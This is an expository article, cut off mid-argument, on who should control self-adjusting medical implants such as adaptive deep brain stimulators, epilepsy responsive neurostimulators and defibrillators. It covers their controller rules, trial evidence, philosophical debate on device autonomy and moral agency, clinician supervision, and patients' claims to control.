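# Ethical oversight of autonomous implanted medical devices: who should have a say in how they operate

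## How an implant adjusts its own treatment, and who can influence it

Implanted medical devices, such as pacemakers, heart defibrillators and brain stimulators, are machines that surgeons place inside the body to treat a disease over years. Older models deliver the treatment a doctor has programmed until somebody changes the program. Many newer ones measure a signal from the body and adjust the treatment themselves, sometimes within a fraction of a second, without input from the patient or doctor. An implant is autonomous to the degree that its designers cannot fully predict its behaviour and its users cannot fully control it. Ethical oversight of such devices concerns who should have a say in how they operate: the patient, the clinician who programs the implant, the manufacturer that writes its software, or the public authorities that allow its sale.

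### Sensor, controller and stimulator

Every self-adjusting implant repeats the same cycle. A sensor measures something in the body, such as the electrical activity of a patch of brain or the rhythm of the heart. A controller, which is the device's rule or algorithm, compares the measurement with a target and sets the treatment accordingly. A stimulator or pump delivers the treatment, which changes the body. The sensor registers the change, and the cycle begins again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output affects the input. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, compare it to a home thermostat.

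An open-loop device has only the stimulator. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) describes it as following fixed settings that a clinician has prescribed, so the brain's activity from moment to moment does not affect its output. People still provide a kind of loop. The patient notices that the tremor is back and mentions it at the next appointment, and the neurologist turns up the dose. For this reason, Marks and colleagues prefer to speak of manual and automated loops. In a manual loop, a person is "in" the loop and makes every change, while in an automated loop, a person is "on" the loop, setting the rules beforehand and checking the records afterwards.

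Deep brain stimulation (DBS) exists in both continuous and adaptive forms. Surgeons place electrodes in parts of the brain that Parkinson's disease affects and run wires to a battery-powered stimulator on the chest. Continuous DBS keeps the current at the same strength day and night, but the patient's needs vary. Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's, wears off between tablets, and slowness, stiffness and tremor return. At the peak of a dose, the drug and stimulation together can be too much and cause involuntary movement (dyskinesia). In an interview for *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (Hannon, 2026), Helen Bronte-Stewart, the Stanford neurologist who led the main trial of adaptive DBS, compared continuous stimulation to taking two blood pressure drugs without ever measuring the blood pressure.

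Adaptive DBS uses the same electrodes to stimulate the brain and to measure the summed electrical activity of nearby nerve cells, a signal of about a millionth of a volt. Part of this signal, the beta rhythm (roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second), tends to be strong when a patient is slow and stiff, and weaker when the drug or the stimulation is working. The controller raises and lowers the current according to the strength of that rhythm.

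### An invented example: a controller with limits of 2.0 and 3.5 mA

The patient, controller and numbers in this example are invented, but the rule is the one used by the slower of two modes in the adaptive stimulator that the American company Medtronic sells. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024) describe the stimulator in detail in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*.

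A clinician has set the controller to keep the current between 2.0 and 3.5 milliamperes (mA), and has set two thresholds for the strength of the beta signal, at 1.0 and 1.6 microvolts. The current rises when the signal is above 1.6 microvolts, falls when it is below 1.0, and holds steady in between. If the current takes two and a half minutes to rise across the whole range and five minutes to fall, which are the default times in Medtronic's device, it rises at 0.6 mA a minute and falls at 0.3 mA a minute.

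The current starts at 2.6 mA. Late in the morning, the patient's tablet wears off and the signal rises to 2.1 microvolts. That is a strong signal, so the current climbs, reaching 3.2 mA after one minute. If the signal stayed strong for another half minute, the current would reach 3.5 mA and stop there, however bad the symptoms became.

Instead the signal falls to 1.3 microvolts, a middling level, so the current stays at 3.2 mA rather than returning to 2.6 mA. The same signal can therefore occur with quite different doses, depending on what happened earlier, and nobody can work out the current dose from the signal alone.

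If a connection fails and the sensor reads only 0.1 microvolts, the signal is below the lower threshold, as it would be with a well-treated brain, so the implant reduces the current. After four minutes the current reaches its lower limit of 2.0 mA, and it stays there as long as the fault lasts, even if the patient by then needs 3.5 mA.

The lower limit protects this patient, but how well depends on the level the clinician chooses. In earlier studies, the adaptive controllers could reduce the current to zero, and Stanslaski and colleagues note that in at least one of those studies symptoms sometimes came back. The clinicians in Medtronic's trial therefore chose a lower limit that still gave acceptable treatment, but they determined it while the patient was on medication. That level of stimulation may be too low once the medication wears off, which is when a lost signal would do the most harm.

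Designers can improve on the invented controller by having the device check whether a reading is plausible. Marks and colleagues want every automated loop to have a fallback mode, such as a fixed setting in the safe and useful range. They describe adaptive DBS systems that may revert to continuous stimulation when interference overloads the amplifier. Faults can also raise the dose. Electrical interference from the heartbeat overlaps with the beta band, and a controller that counted it as beta would raise the current for no reason. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, clinicians who programmed the commercial system for eight patients listed wrong adjustments caused by interference as one of the problems they had to solve.

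The clinician sets the real thresholds through a fixed procedure. With the patient off medication, the clinician finds the highest safe current that controls symptoms with minimal side effects, and this becomes the upper limit. With the patient on medication, the clinician finds the lowest current that still controls symptoms, and this becomes the lower limit. With the patient off medication again, the clinician runs the stimulator at the lower limit for 30 seconds and takes the average signal as the upper threshold, then runs it at the upper limit and takes the average as the lower threshold. Because the thresholds are derived from the limits, the automatic part of the treatment always depends on the clinician's judgement, made with the patient in the room, about which symptoms count as controlled and which side effects count as tolerable.

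Medtronic's faster mode is meant to shorten long bursts of beta activity, whereas the slower mode follows the rise and fall of the medication. The faster mode has a single threshold. When the signal stays above it for a fraction of a second, the current rises to the upper limit in 250 milliseconds, and it falls just as quickly when the signal drops below the threshold. If the signal crosses the threshold on one side of the brain, the current changes on both sides. Patients can sometimes feel these fast changes as tingling.

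### The devices, and how much they learn

An implant's controller can follow a fixed rule that is the same for every patient, or a rule whose form is fixed but whose numbers a clinician adjusts for each patient. A learning controller instead changes its rule using data it gathers after implantation, so its designers did not decide every response in advance.

Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) adjusts treatment using a rule that Medtronic wrote and clinicians tune. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices, lists ten main settings in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025). They include the frequency band, the two thresholds, the ramp times and the two limits, each of which the clinician can set anywhere from 0 to 25.5 mA. Nothing in the rule changes between clinic visits.

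Responsive neurostimulation (RNS) treats epilepsy that drugs do not control. NeuroPace's RNS System, which the FDA approved in 2013, sits in the skull and continuously analyses brain activity. It uses up to three detection tools, which a clinician configures for the patient's seizure pattern. When a measured feature passes its threshold, the device delivers one or two short bursts of current to interrupt the seizure. If the abnormal activity continues, it can try again, up to five times for one event, and then must wait until the detection clears. There is also a daily maximum. Marks and colleagues cite a post-approval study of 324 patients in which seizures fell by 82% among the 255 who counted towards the main result.

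This too is a tuned rule, though one feature comes closer to learning than anything in adaptive DBS. For two of the three detection tools, the clinician can choose a threshold that changes automatically according to a fixed formula. The device keeps comparing recent brain activity with a longer baseline, which it also updates.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) watches the heart for dangerously fast rhythms. It can first try a burst of rapid pacing, which patients usually don't feel, and it gives a shock if the rhythm persists. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) describes ICDs as acting on their own "by preset rules". Clinicians adjust those rules by programming how fast a rhythm must be, and how long it must last, before the device acts.

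Automated insulin delivery is the most widely used similar closed-loop system, with over a million users, but it is worn rather than implanted, and people can take it off. An algorithm calculates a dose from the readings of a glucose sensor under the skin and other inputs, then controls a pump that delivers the insulin. In systems sold in the United States, the algorithm is part of the pump's firmware. To revise it, a manufacturer has to produce the same clinical evidence as for a new algorithm, so the dosing rule stays fixed even though it uses the wearer's data all day.

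By this classification, no implant on the market contains a learning controller in the full sense. Marks and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that make stimulators, state that the available devices have no embedded artificial intelligence; an implant's small processor and battery leave little room for it. The learning happens outside the body and more slowly. RNS implants send their recordings to an online database, where researchers can compare many patients and design better detection rules. Clinicians and the manufacturer can later load these rules into the device. For the heart, AbuBaha and colleagues found controllers that learn by trial and reward only in computer simulations. Even there, they would let such a controller only propose an action, and a second, conventional rule would veto anything outside approved bounds.

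Lu and Miao call artificial intelligence the engine of the "smart" part of closed-loop systems, but the epilepsy and Parkinson's implants in their own comparison of devices use thresholds. Arguments about oversight should distinguish implants that run on artificial intelligence from those that follow a tuned rule. When an implant with a tuned rule does something unwelcome, a clinician can find the setting that caused it and change it.

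### The evidence for adaptive deep brain stimulation

Medtronic's ADAPT-PD trial is the largest test of adaptive DBS so far. Bronte-Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe. All already had a Medtronic stimulator and were doing consistently well on continuous stimulation. They had a month of observation on their old settings, followed by up to two months of adjustment. Those who tolerated both adaptive modes then spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one spent 30 days in that. Anyone who wished could then continue for about ten months.

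Participants kept a diary of the main measure, "on" time (hours when symptoms are under control) without troublesome dyskinesia. A participant counted as a success if they had less than two hours a day less of this time with adaptive stimulation than with continuous stimulation, and the trial's target was success in at least half of participants. In the slower, two-threshold mode, 91% of 40 participants succeeded, as did 79% of 35 in the faster mode.

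These figures show that adaptive stimulation is seldom much worse than continuous stimulation, but they are weaker evidence that it is better. A participant who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would still count as a success, because the margin was two hours, and the investigators set that margin after the fact. The more favourable numbers come from exploratory comparisons. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview* reports a gain of 1.3 hours of good time a day in the slower mode and 0.6 hours in the faster one, and the company regards only the first as clinically significant. Participants knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and the comparison was not randomised. Medtronic accepts that it therefore cannot claim superiority.

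The company also advertises that 98% of participants preferred the adaptive version, which is 44 of the 45 people who reached the evaluation phase. Of the 68 who enrolled, 57 had a brain signal strong enough to guide the stimulation, clinicians tried to set up adaptive stimulation in 52, and 45 tolerated it. Of everyone who enrolled, 65% chose to stay on it. Both percentages are correct, but a patient deciding whether to ask for adaptive stimulation needs the second one.

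Unwanted effects of the stimulation were most frequent while the device was being set up and adjusted. In Medtronic's safety figures, which cover a somewhat larger group, 39 of the 70 people who went through this phase had at least one such effect, most often a worsening of their Parkinson's symptoms. Reprogramming resolved all but one of the effects in this phase. The number of people affected fell only slightly once the settings were chosen, from about 19.5 a month to 17 in the month of evaluation that followed, then dropped sharply to 1.7 a month in the long-term follow-up.

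Adaptive stimulation saved less energy in ADAPT-PD than earlier work had suggested it would. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, in which adaptive stimulation used about 55% less energy. In ADAPT-PD the reduction was 15% in the faster mode and 13% in the slower. The lower limit probably explains part of the difference, because it keeps the current from falling to zero. Long-term results with the commercial system remain scarce, according to the same review. Small reports from ordinary practice are consistent with the trial. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, for example, six of the eight patients chose to remain on adaptive stimulation, but they too knew which treatment they were getting.

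The FDA approved the adaptive function in Medtronic's Percept implants on 20 February 2025, and Medtronic (2025) announced it four days later. Japan had allowed it since 2020 and Europe since January 2025. The US approval covered a new programming option for existing hardware. Medtronic had built the function into the implants from the start but left it switched off, so clinicians can turn it on by software in people who had their operation years earlier. Medtronic said more than 40,000 patients worldwide had these implants.

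A more ambitious version exists only in research. Ordinary DBS does little to improve walking, but in June 2026 a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a study of five people whose stimulators followed the rhythm of their steps. The device detected brain signals that accompany the swing of the left or right leg and adjusted the current within fractions of a second. Participants walked more evenly in the laboratory and reported fewer falls at home. Those who stayed in the study compared adaptive and ordinary stimulation at home without knowing which was on, and chose to keep the adaptive treatment for more than a year afterwards.

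Five people are too few to show how often this would work, but the study does show how much the controller depends on manual preparation. In New Atlas' *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again*, the neurosurgeon Doris Wang explained that the most useful signal came from the surface of the brain in some participants and from deeper structures in others. Her team had to find it by testing each person in detail, using extra electrodes that ordinary patients do not have. For wide use, she argued, devices will need to discover each patient's signals automatically, "with minimal clinician intervention". That would be a step towards a learning controller, and clinicians would lose one of their main ways of influencing the device.

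### Seven kinds of input

People can influence what an implant does in at least seven ways, and a person can have one kind of influence without the others. A person may be able to see the data the device records, report effects such as a symptom or an odd sensation to someone who can act on the report, adjust the treatment within existing limits, or stop the device. A person may also be able to choose the goal of treatment, such as whether steadier movement is worth some loss of clear speech, set the limits within which the controller operates, or change the software, and with it the rule the controller follows.

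The table shows who holds each kind today. The adaptive DBS column is based on the FDA and Stanslaski and colleagues, and the RNS column on Marks and colleagues, who draw on NeuroPace's manuals. The ICD column gives usual clinical practice. Details vary by model, and the manual for the particular device is authoritative.

| Kind of input | Adaptive DBS | RNS | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the data | Clinician sees signal and dose history; patient sees current settings | Clinician, through an online database | Clinician, at device checks and by remote monitoring |
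| Reporting effects | Patient, who can also mark an event so that the device records it | Patient, who can also swipe a magnet to store a recording | Patient |
| Adjusting within limits | Controller; patient as far as the clinician permits | Controller | Controller |
| Stopping the device | Patient can pause adaptive control, and a fixed dose then runs | Patient can suspend stimulation with a magnet, unless the clinician has disabled this | Clinician |
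| Choosing the treatment goal | Clinician, through the choice of signal, thresholds and mode | Clinician, through the choice of patterns to detect | Clinician, through the choice of rhythms to treat |
| Setting the limits | Clinician | Clinician, under a ceiling from the manufacturer | Clinician |
| Changing the software | Manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Manufacturer, with the regulator's approval |

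Most of the patient's entries are in the upper rows, and even those give the patient less control than they appear to. When a person with adaptive DBS presses "pause", the stimulator returns to a constant level that the clinician chose in advance, so the clinician still determines the dose. In ADAPT-PD, the investigators told participants to use the pause whenever they felt that adaptive stimulation was not working well, and to notify the clinician, so the pause served as much to report effects as to stop adaptive stimulation. The RNS magnet does interrupt treatment, but only while the patient holds it within an inch of the implant.

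The limits set on a device can have large consequences for patients, and the best evidence comes from ICDs. Early devices often gave shocks or pacing for rhythms that were harmless or would have stopped by themselves. AbuBaha and colleagues review the trials that compared different settings. In MADIT-RIT, with 1,500 patients, clinicians programmed some ICDs to act only on faster rhythms or only after a longer delay. The share of patients who received a first inappropriate treatment fell from 20% to about 4%, and among those with the higher rate setting the risk of death was less than half of that under conventional settings. ADVANCE III, with 1,902 patients, varied how many fast heartbeats the device had to count before it acted. Requiring 30 out of 40 instead of 18 out of 24 cut inappropriate shocks from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, with no increase in fainting or deaths. The differences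 in both trials came from a few programmed numbers that patients ordinarily cannot see or change.

The goal of treatment is harder to identify, because no device setting states it explicitly. An adaptive stimulator regulates the beta signal, a proxy for how well the patient moves. The signal a device regulates can differ considerably from the goal. Some spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain hold constant the response of nerve fibres to each pulse, but Marks and colleagues caution that this response is not known to measure pain. In adaptive DBS, clinicians set the goal through choices that look technical. Stanslaski and colleagues suggest the slower mode for a patient whose movement fluctuates uncomfortably, and the faster one for a patient who moves well but whose speech suffers at higher currents. A clinician who chooses between the modes is therefore ranking one complaint above another,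 whether or not the patient has been asked which matters more.

Changing the software is the most powerful input because it can alter every other input in the table. For implants, manufacturers and regulators control those changes, but insulin delivery shows that users can sometimes take control themselves. People with diabetes who were tired of waiting for commercial products wrote their own control algorithms and connected them to existing sensors and pumps. According to Marks and colleagues, these home-made systems were in daily use before any company's and still achieve better results than commercial ones. Their users worked without support from manufacturers, clinicians or the FDA, partly because they had physical access to the hardware, whereas people with brain implants cannot replace the stimulator themselves.

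## When an implant counts as autonomous

Writers on closed-loop implants use the word "autonomous" in several senses, sometimes within one sentence. Lu and Miao, for example, call closed-loop systems more autonomous because they determine in real time when and how much to stimulate, and add that this challenges people's control over their own mental and emotional states. The word first describes a device that works without a command, but the concern is about a person's control over her own life. It helps to give each sense its own name, because a device can become more autonomous without reducing the person's autonomy.

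A device operates automatically if it acts without a command, as refrigerators and all closed-loop devices do. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, use the term "system autonomy" for devices that their engineers cannot fully predict and their users cannot fully control. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, a review of published studies, defines personal autonomy as a person's right to make informed, voluntary decisions about their healthcare in line with their own values and beliefs. None of the studies it reviewed explicitly discussed patients' self-determination or their control over their own mental processes. Most reported that participants had given consent, but only five looked at how patients reached the decision.

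A device and its user can both gain autonomy. Kellmeyer and colleagues describe a completely paralysed patient who spells out words through a brain-computer interface, which translates brain activity into computer commands. A learning algorithm that helps select the letters makes the device less predictable, yet the patient can again take part in decisions about her care. Kellmeyer and colleagues suggest giving her the final say over the text. They also worry that a patient's autonomy could shrink as the device's grows.

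### From four criteria to system autonomy

Kellmeyer and colleagues start from people and ask how far the same standards fit a machine. In their account, an autonomous agent must meet four criteria:

1. It interacts with objects or with other agents.
2. It has a reliable capacity to make decisions.
3. It is the actual originator of particular actions.
4. It acts in accordance with its beliefs.

The criteria do not fit every patient. Someone in a minimally conscious state may be able to agree or refuse without being able to start an action herself. For people, the criteria are therefore supplemented by a working definition based on the person's own experience. Personal autonomy arises when a person feels that her actions match her motives, and ideally the actions also fit her lasting character and values.

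It is easy to imagine a machine that interacts, makes decisions and originates actions, but harder to imagine one that has beliefs. Kellmeyer and colleagues accept that it stretches the word too far to say a thermostat "believes" the room is too hot when it turns on the air conditioning, because its behaviour is so simple. They find it more plausible to speak of beliefs when a machine learns, adapts and behaves in ways that nobody can fully predict, and on that basis they ascribe a limited degree of agency to it. In their view, this kind of autonomy increases with how adaptive the device is.

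Unpredictability is weak grounds for attributing beliefs to a machine, since the weather is also hard to predict and nobody concludes that it has beliefs. Unpredictability does show that no designer chose the machine's response in advance. Kellmeyer and colleagues also claim that an adaptive learning device "certainly seems to satisfy our criteria for moral agency", although none of the four criteria mentions moral reasons. They then limit the comparison, saying that devices may resemble people in being able to act, but not in being able to reflect on whether an action is right.

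### A thermostat, a defibrillator and two brain stimulators

A fair test of whether a device is predictable is whether its designer could work out what it did from a complete record of what its sensor measured. A thermostat always passes this test. Nobody knows exactly when it will next switch on, but only because nobody knows exactly when the room will warm up. Since a thermostat is predictable in this sense and anyone in the room can change its setting, it has no system autonomy, although it operates automatically all day.

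An ICD is just as predictable by this test. An engineer with a recording of the heart and a list of the programmed settings can work out whether the device would have given a shock. This includes mistaken shocks, because a rule that misclassified a rhythm would misclassify the same rhythm again. Up to 13% of patients received mistaken shocks in the observational studies that Kellmeyer and colleagues cite. The patient has no control over whether the shock comes, but a definition that requires both unpredictability and lack of control still gives an ICD little system autonomy. A painful shock that the patient cannot stop is nevertheless a reason for oversight.

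A threshold-based adaptive DBS controller is more predictable than it looks. Its dose depends partly on earlier signals, as in the invented example, so a clinician who sees only one reading may find the dose baffling. But a designer with the starting dose, the settings and the full recording could reconstruct every change. Marks and colleagues call an algorithm "locked" when it always produces the same output from the same inputs and does not learn from use. The threshold controller is locked in this sense, and the patient can also pause it.

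Kellmeyer and colleagues contrast an epilepsy device whose engineer has fixed every response with one whose learning controller draws its own inferences from the patient's brain activity and stimulates accordingly. Suppose the learning device has spent six months revising which patterns it treats. With all the recordings and the learning procedure, its designers might be able to reproduce its current rule. But they could not have told the patient before the operation what the rule would become, and reading it afterwards may not explain why the device treats one pattern and ignores another. The patient receives treatment that nobody selected or reviewed. Of these devices, only the learning controller has much system autonomy, and no implant on the market contains one.

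Predictability also does not capture the importance of what a device selects. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At the operational level, a device selects the means to a fixed objective, as a pacemaker does. At the strategic level, it selects or ranks objectives within a wider goal, as a self-driving car does when it takes a detour to avoid traffic. The third level, moral autonomy, requires recognising a principle as a reason for acting, and Richter attributes it only to people.

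Adaptive DBS is operational by this standard, since the clinician chooses the goal and the controller only finds the current needed to reach it. A stimulator for depression may go further. Richter discusses a woman at a funeral, where sadness is appropriate. Her device responds to her brain activity but has no information about where she is. If it treats the sadness, it in effect determines whether she grieves. A fixed rule that its designers understood completely could have the same result.

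### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers are not present when an implant adjusts its treatment, so it is the patient or clinician who might notice a problem. What they can do about it depends on whether they must approve each adjustment (in the loop), can monitor and override the device (on the loop), or can do neither (out of the loop).

Marks and colleagues describe automation as moving the clinician from "in the loop", where she makes every change, to "on the loop", where she supervises. They argue that the clinical team then intervenes less often but bears no less responsibility. They also expect the clinician to keep a good "mental model" of the device, meaning an accurate understanding of how it behaves.

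Kellmeyer and colleagues apply similar terms to the patient. She is in the loop if the device gives her information and some control, for example by warning her of a coming seizure, and out of the loop if it works without notifying her. A patient who gets a warning but cannot alter the stimulation is arguably in the loop by this definition, but not by that of Marks and colleagues, which requires her to make changes herself. The clearest definition is that a person is in the loop if treatment changes only when she acts, on the loop if she can follow what the device does and intervene, and out of the loop if she can do neither in time. These categories can differ between people involved with the same implant. When an ICD fires, the patient is out of the loop, while the cardiologist who reads the record the next day is at most on the loop.

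In practice, clinicians are only loosely on the loop. Marks and colleagues justify automation partly by pointing out that adjustments at clinic visits are "infrequent and static" and that some bursts of brain activity last only seconds. Those are good reasons to let a controller adjust the dose, but they also mean that the clinician cannot supervise the adjustments as they happen. If a patient visits every three months and the signal in Medtronic's faster mode crosses the threshold once a minute, the current will change about 130,000 times between visits.

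The clinician can check the records afterwards, but they have gaps too. According to Marks and colleagues, the RNS implant itself holds up to 32 minutes of brain recordings, a time-stamped list of events that covers one or two days, and hourly event counts for 28 days. Unless the patient or a carer has transferred the data to the online database, a clinician who opens the record after three months will find hourly counts for only the last four weeks.

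Alerts help with faults that designers have foreseen, such as a reading outside the expected range, but not when the device works as specified and the patient dislikes the result. An adaptive stimulator cannot detect slurred speech, for example, so the clinician learns of it only if the patient reports it or comes to the clinic. The FDA also warns, in guidance on closed-loop devices summarised by Marks and colleagues, that people who supervise automation grow complacent, lose track of what the system is doing, trust it too readily and lose the skill to take over. Seeing the patient a few times a year is unlikely to protect a clinician from these problems.

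### What professionals meant by a "smart" implant

For *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)*, Haddow, Harmon and Gilman (2015) interviewed eleven people, including physicians, lawyers, an engineer, a bioethicist, a regulator and one person with an implant, and asked them what would make an implant "smart". The engineer said that a smart technology takes information from sensors and makes a decision based on it. The bioethicist mentioned complexity and responsiveness, and a government researcher thought of something that acts by itself. One lawyer did not mind if the computing took place on the other side of the world, but thought that a device that only gave a clinician information before an injection was monitoring. The regulator had never heard the word "smart" used in a regulatory context.

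Many of these answers describe a closed loop, and few concern unpredictability. A physician said that pacemakers and ICDs almost had an element of artificial intelligence, but then described a list of if-then rules. Haddow and colleagues arrange implants along a continuum of smartness. They reserve the highest level for a device that changes its own monitoring criteria after assessing its surroundings, which comes close to a learning controller.

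The interviewees also tended to regard a device as smarter if it was new, if they did not work with it themselves or if it was in the brain, none of which has much to do with autonomy. DBS seemed smart to them because it is in the brain, although ordinary patients' stimulators at the time delivered constant stimulation. Eleven interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and Haddow and colleagues did not intend them to, but the answers suggest that "smart" is a poor guide to which implants need oversight. The researchers' own worry about automated treatment is more useful. They warn that once the physician has programmed the device, she may lose touch with the patient's needs, including the need to adjust the device.

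### Could an implant be a moral agent?

If nobody chose a treatment that alters a patient's mind, it is unclear whether anyone has wronged her. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem through rights that protect the mind, such as proposed rights to mental integrity and freedom of thought. People usually hold such rights against other moral agents, so lightning that sets off an epileptic seizure infringes no right. A doctor does infringe a patient's rights by using an open-loop stimulator that causes mental effects she did not consent to. But no human selected the stimulation if a self-learning device caused those effects.

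Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient, X, who receives a self-learning implant for depression. She consents to adaptive stimulation of her serotonin system, which her earlier antidepressants also targeted. Some months later, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and begins to stimulate the brain's dopamine-based reward circuits instead. The episode does not develop, but X becomes euphoric and impulsive and has less self-control. Tesink and colleagues compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and decides during the operation to perform another procedure as well. They argue that X's consent to an adaptive device was not consent to everything it might do.

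They doubt that either the designer or the doctor infringed X's rights. The designer has less control over a self-learning algorithm with every new input, and the doctor may find out what the device has done only after the effect has occurred. That leaves the device, which could infringe a right only if it were a moral agent.

The case for calling an implant an agent comes from functionalist philosophers, who define agency by what a system does, whether or not it experiences anything. In an influential 2004 account, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders say an agent must be interactive, meaning it responds to its surroundings; autonomous, meaning it can change its state without an outside stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which it responds. On their account, an agent whose actions have moral consequences is a moral agent, even if it has no mind. Tesink and colleagues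 add a practical argument from the same literature, that treating a system as a mere tool makes its behaviour harder to explain and govern once that behaviour no longer follows from any one person's intentions.

Many critics reply that a moral agent must also be able to reason about moral rules, and that this takes consciousness. It is not clear that any artificial system is conscious. Others object that an agent must be answerable for what it does, and that nobody can hold a controller responsible in this way. A chapter on *levels of abstraction and morality* criticises the method behind the functionalist account, which makes moral agency depend on the level of detail at which an observer describes a system. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show differences between computers and human moral agents, and asks whether designers remain responsible for an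 agent that changes its own programming.

Tesink and colleagues assume a "minimal" moral agency that does not require consciousness, though they do not claim to settle the dispute. They respond to the point about answerability by separating whether an agent has crossed a boundary from whether it deserves blame. On this view, a device could infringe a right without being responsible for doing so.

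Even the functionalist definition of autonomy covers few devices. It requires a device to be able to change its own rule, which a threshold controller cannot do even though it responds to its surroundings, and no implant on the market clearly qualifies. If a learning controller can infringe a right without being to blame, the right is harder to exercise. People can normally demand a justification or an apology from whoever infringes their rights, but a patient cannot usefully demand either from her implant and has to turn to her doctor or the manufacturer.

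Tesink and colleagues consider the objection that in practice people would go to the physician anyway. They answer that a doctor who knowingly lets the stimulation continue can be complicit only if another agent is committing the wrong. But they accept that one can also judge the same doctor for negligence or failure to act, and neither requires a second wrongdoer. The device's agency then makes little difference to what the doctor ought to do.

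Somebody also made an earlier choice in X's case, which was to let the controller reach the reward circuits. Tesink and colleagues doubt that a device could always consult a doctor before an unusual action, since the delay might harm a patient who needs immediate treatment. A fixed restriction to the circuits X had agreed to would cause no delay. Kellmeyer and colleagues mention a related argument that whoever decides how much freedom to build into a device remains accountable for whatever it does.

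### Two agents, one agent or a hybrid

Even if a learning implant were a moral agent, it would still matter whether it is a separate agent or part of X, because her rights protect her against others. Tesink and colleagues describe three possible relations between an implant and its user.

If the device and its user are two agents, the device can interfere with the user's mind as another person could. The stimulation of X's reward circuits went beyond what she had consented to, so it could infringe her rights.

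If X and her device are one agent, the device cannot infringe her rights. The argument for this view is that stimulation may shape so many of a user's moods and intentions that nobody can separate its effects from the brain's own. The philosopher Walter Glannon, whom Tesink and colleagues cite, sees no fundamental difference between sharing control with an implant and sharing it with the unconscious processes of a normal brain. X's euphoria would then no more infringe her rights than a memory that comes to mind unsought.

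On the hybrid view, device and user are separate agents that sometimes act as one. X's rights would apply when the device acts on its own and probably not when the two act together. Tesink and colleagues admit it may be hard to tell which is happening. Joint action normally requires each party to be aware of the other's intentions, and a user is unlikely to have that awareness when the device's algorithm is opaque.

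The one-agent view oddly implies that the more thoroughly an implant shapes a person's mind, the less her rights protect her from it. But causal influence alone does not make something part of a person. If somebody slips a drug into her drink, it may also shape her moods and intentions, and she can still complain about it. The people who built, programmed and updated the implant also remain separate from her on any view. Tesink and colleagues allow for this when they say that rights stop applying only if no other person is infringing them.

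### Oversight without an answer about agency

Nobody had predicted the new stimulation in X's case, and nobody was supervising when it began. Both are true whether or not her implant is an agent, and they call for different kinds of input. To address unpredictability, someone has to decide beforehand which rules the controller may change and by how much, then test the results. Supervision requires someone to receive the patient's reports, read the records and be able to stop the device in time.

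Unpredictability and lack of supervision can occur separately. A learning controller on trial in a hospital may be unpredictable while staff watch it constantly. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) follows rules that its makers understand completely, but it can still give a mistaken shock when nobody can prevent it. A regulator who looked only for intelligent or unpredictable devices would miss the ICD.

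Richter holds that devices cannot bear responsibility, but that a patient may leave even strategic choices to a device as long as she can understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what it does. A clinician or regulator can check whether she can do these things without first deciding whether her implant is an agent.

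## The patient's claim to control and to be heard

Benjamin Stecher, who has Parkinson's disease and had long championed adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS), stopped using it in September 2026. In *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), on his blog Tomorrow Edition, he describes several weeks in which his stimulator kept dropping to the lowest dose his clinic had allowed. That dose suited him when he was asleep, but during the day it left him slower than he had been for some time, with slurred speech and a shuffling walk. He also froze more often and had a few falls.

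Stecher blames his controller's reliance on the beta signal, which can be weak even when a patient needs more current. Voluntary movement or medication can obscure the signal, and it can fade while symptoms get worse. Continuous DBS had let him make small adjustments at home, but his adaptive system left even minor changes to the clinic, so he could not correct the dose himself. He therefore switched back to continuous stimulation "for now", with some guilt about the hours his clinical team had spent tuning the adaptive settings.

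In a note published with the post, the neurologist Alfonso Fasano says that adaptive DBS can do more than detect beta frequencies and that "we're learning new tricks daily" now that it is on the market. He answers the complaint about relying on a single signal, but not the one about patient control.

This is one man's account, published without recordings from his device. Parkinson's also fluctuates and progresses, so the controller may have been only part of the problem. Other patients have done better. The eight people in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* rated themselves at home during two weeks of each kind of stimulation. As a group, they reported better overall well-being on the adaptive kind, but only three improved significantly as individuals.

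Stecher's case shows how little a patient may be able to do when a controller fails in this way, though not how often such failures occur. He felt the effects and suffered the falls, but his only remedy between appointments was to give up automatic control entirely. Three arguments could justify giving patients like him more say. They support different kinds of input, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

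### The implant as part of the body

People have rights over their own bodies that they do not have over hospital equipment. If an implant counts as part of the body, some of those rights may cover it too. The argument has four steps:

1. A person has a strong right to the parts of her body, whether or not she ever bought them or received them from anyone.
2. She has this right because of what the parts do in her body.
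3. An implant that does much of the work of a biological organ therefore has the same status as the organ, just as a transplanted kidney has.
4. The patient has the same kind of right to such an implant as she has to her organs.

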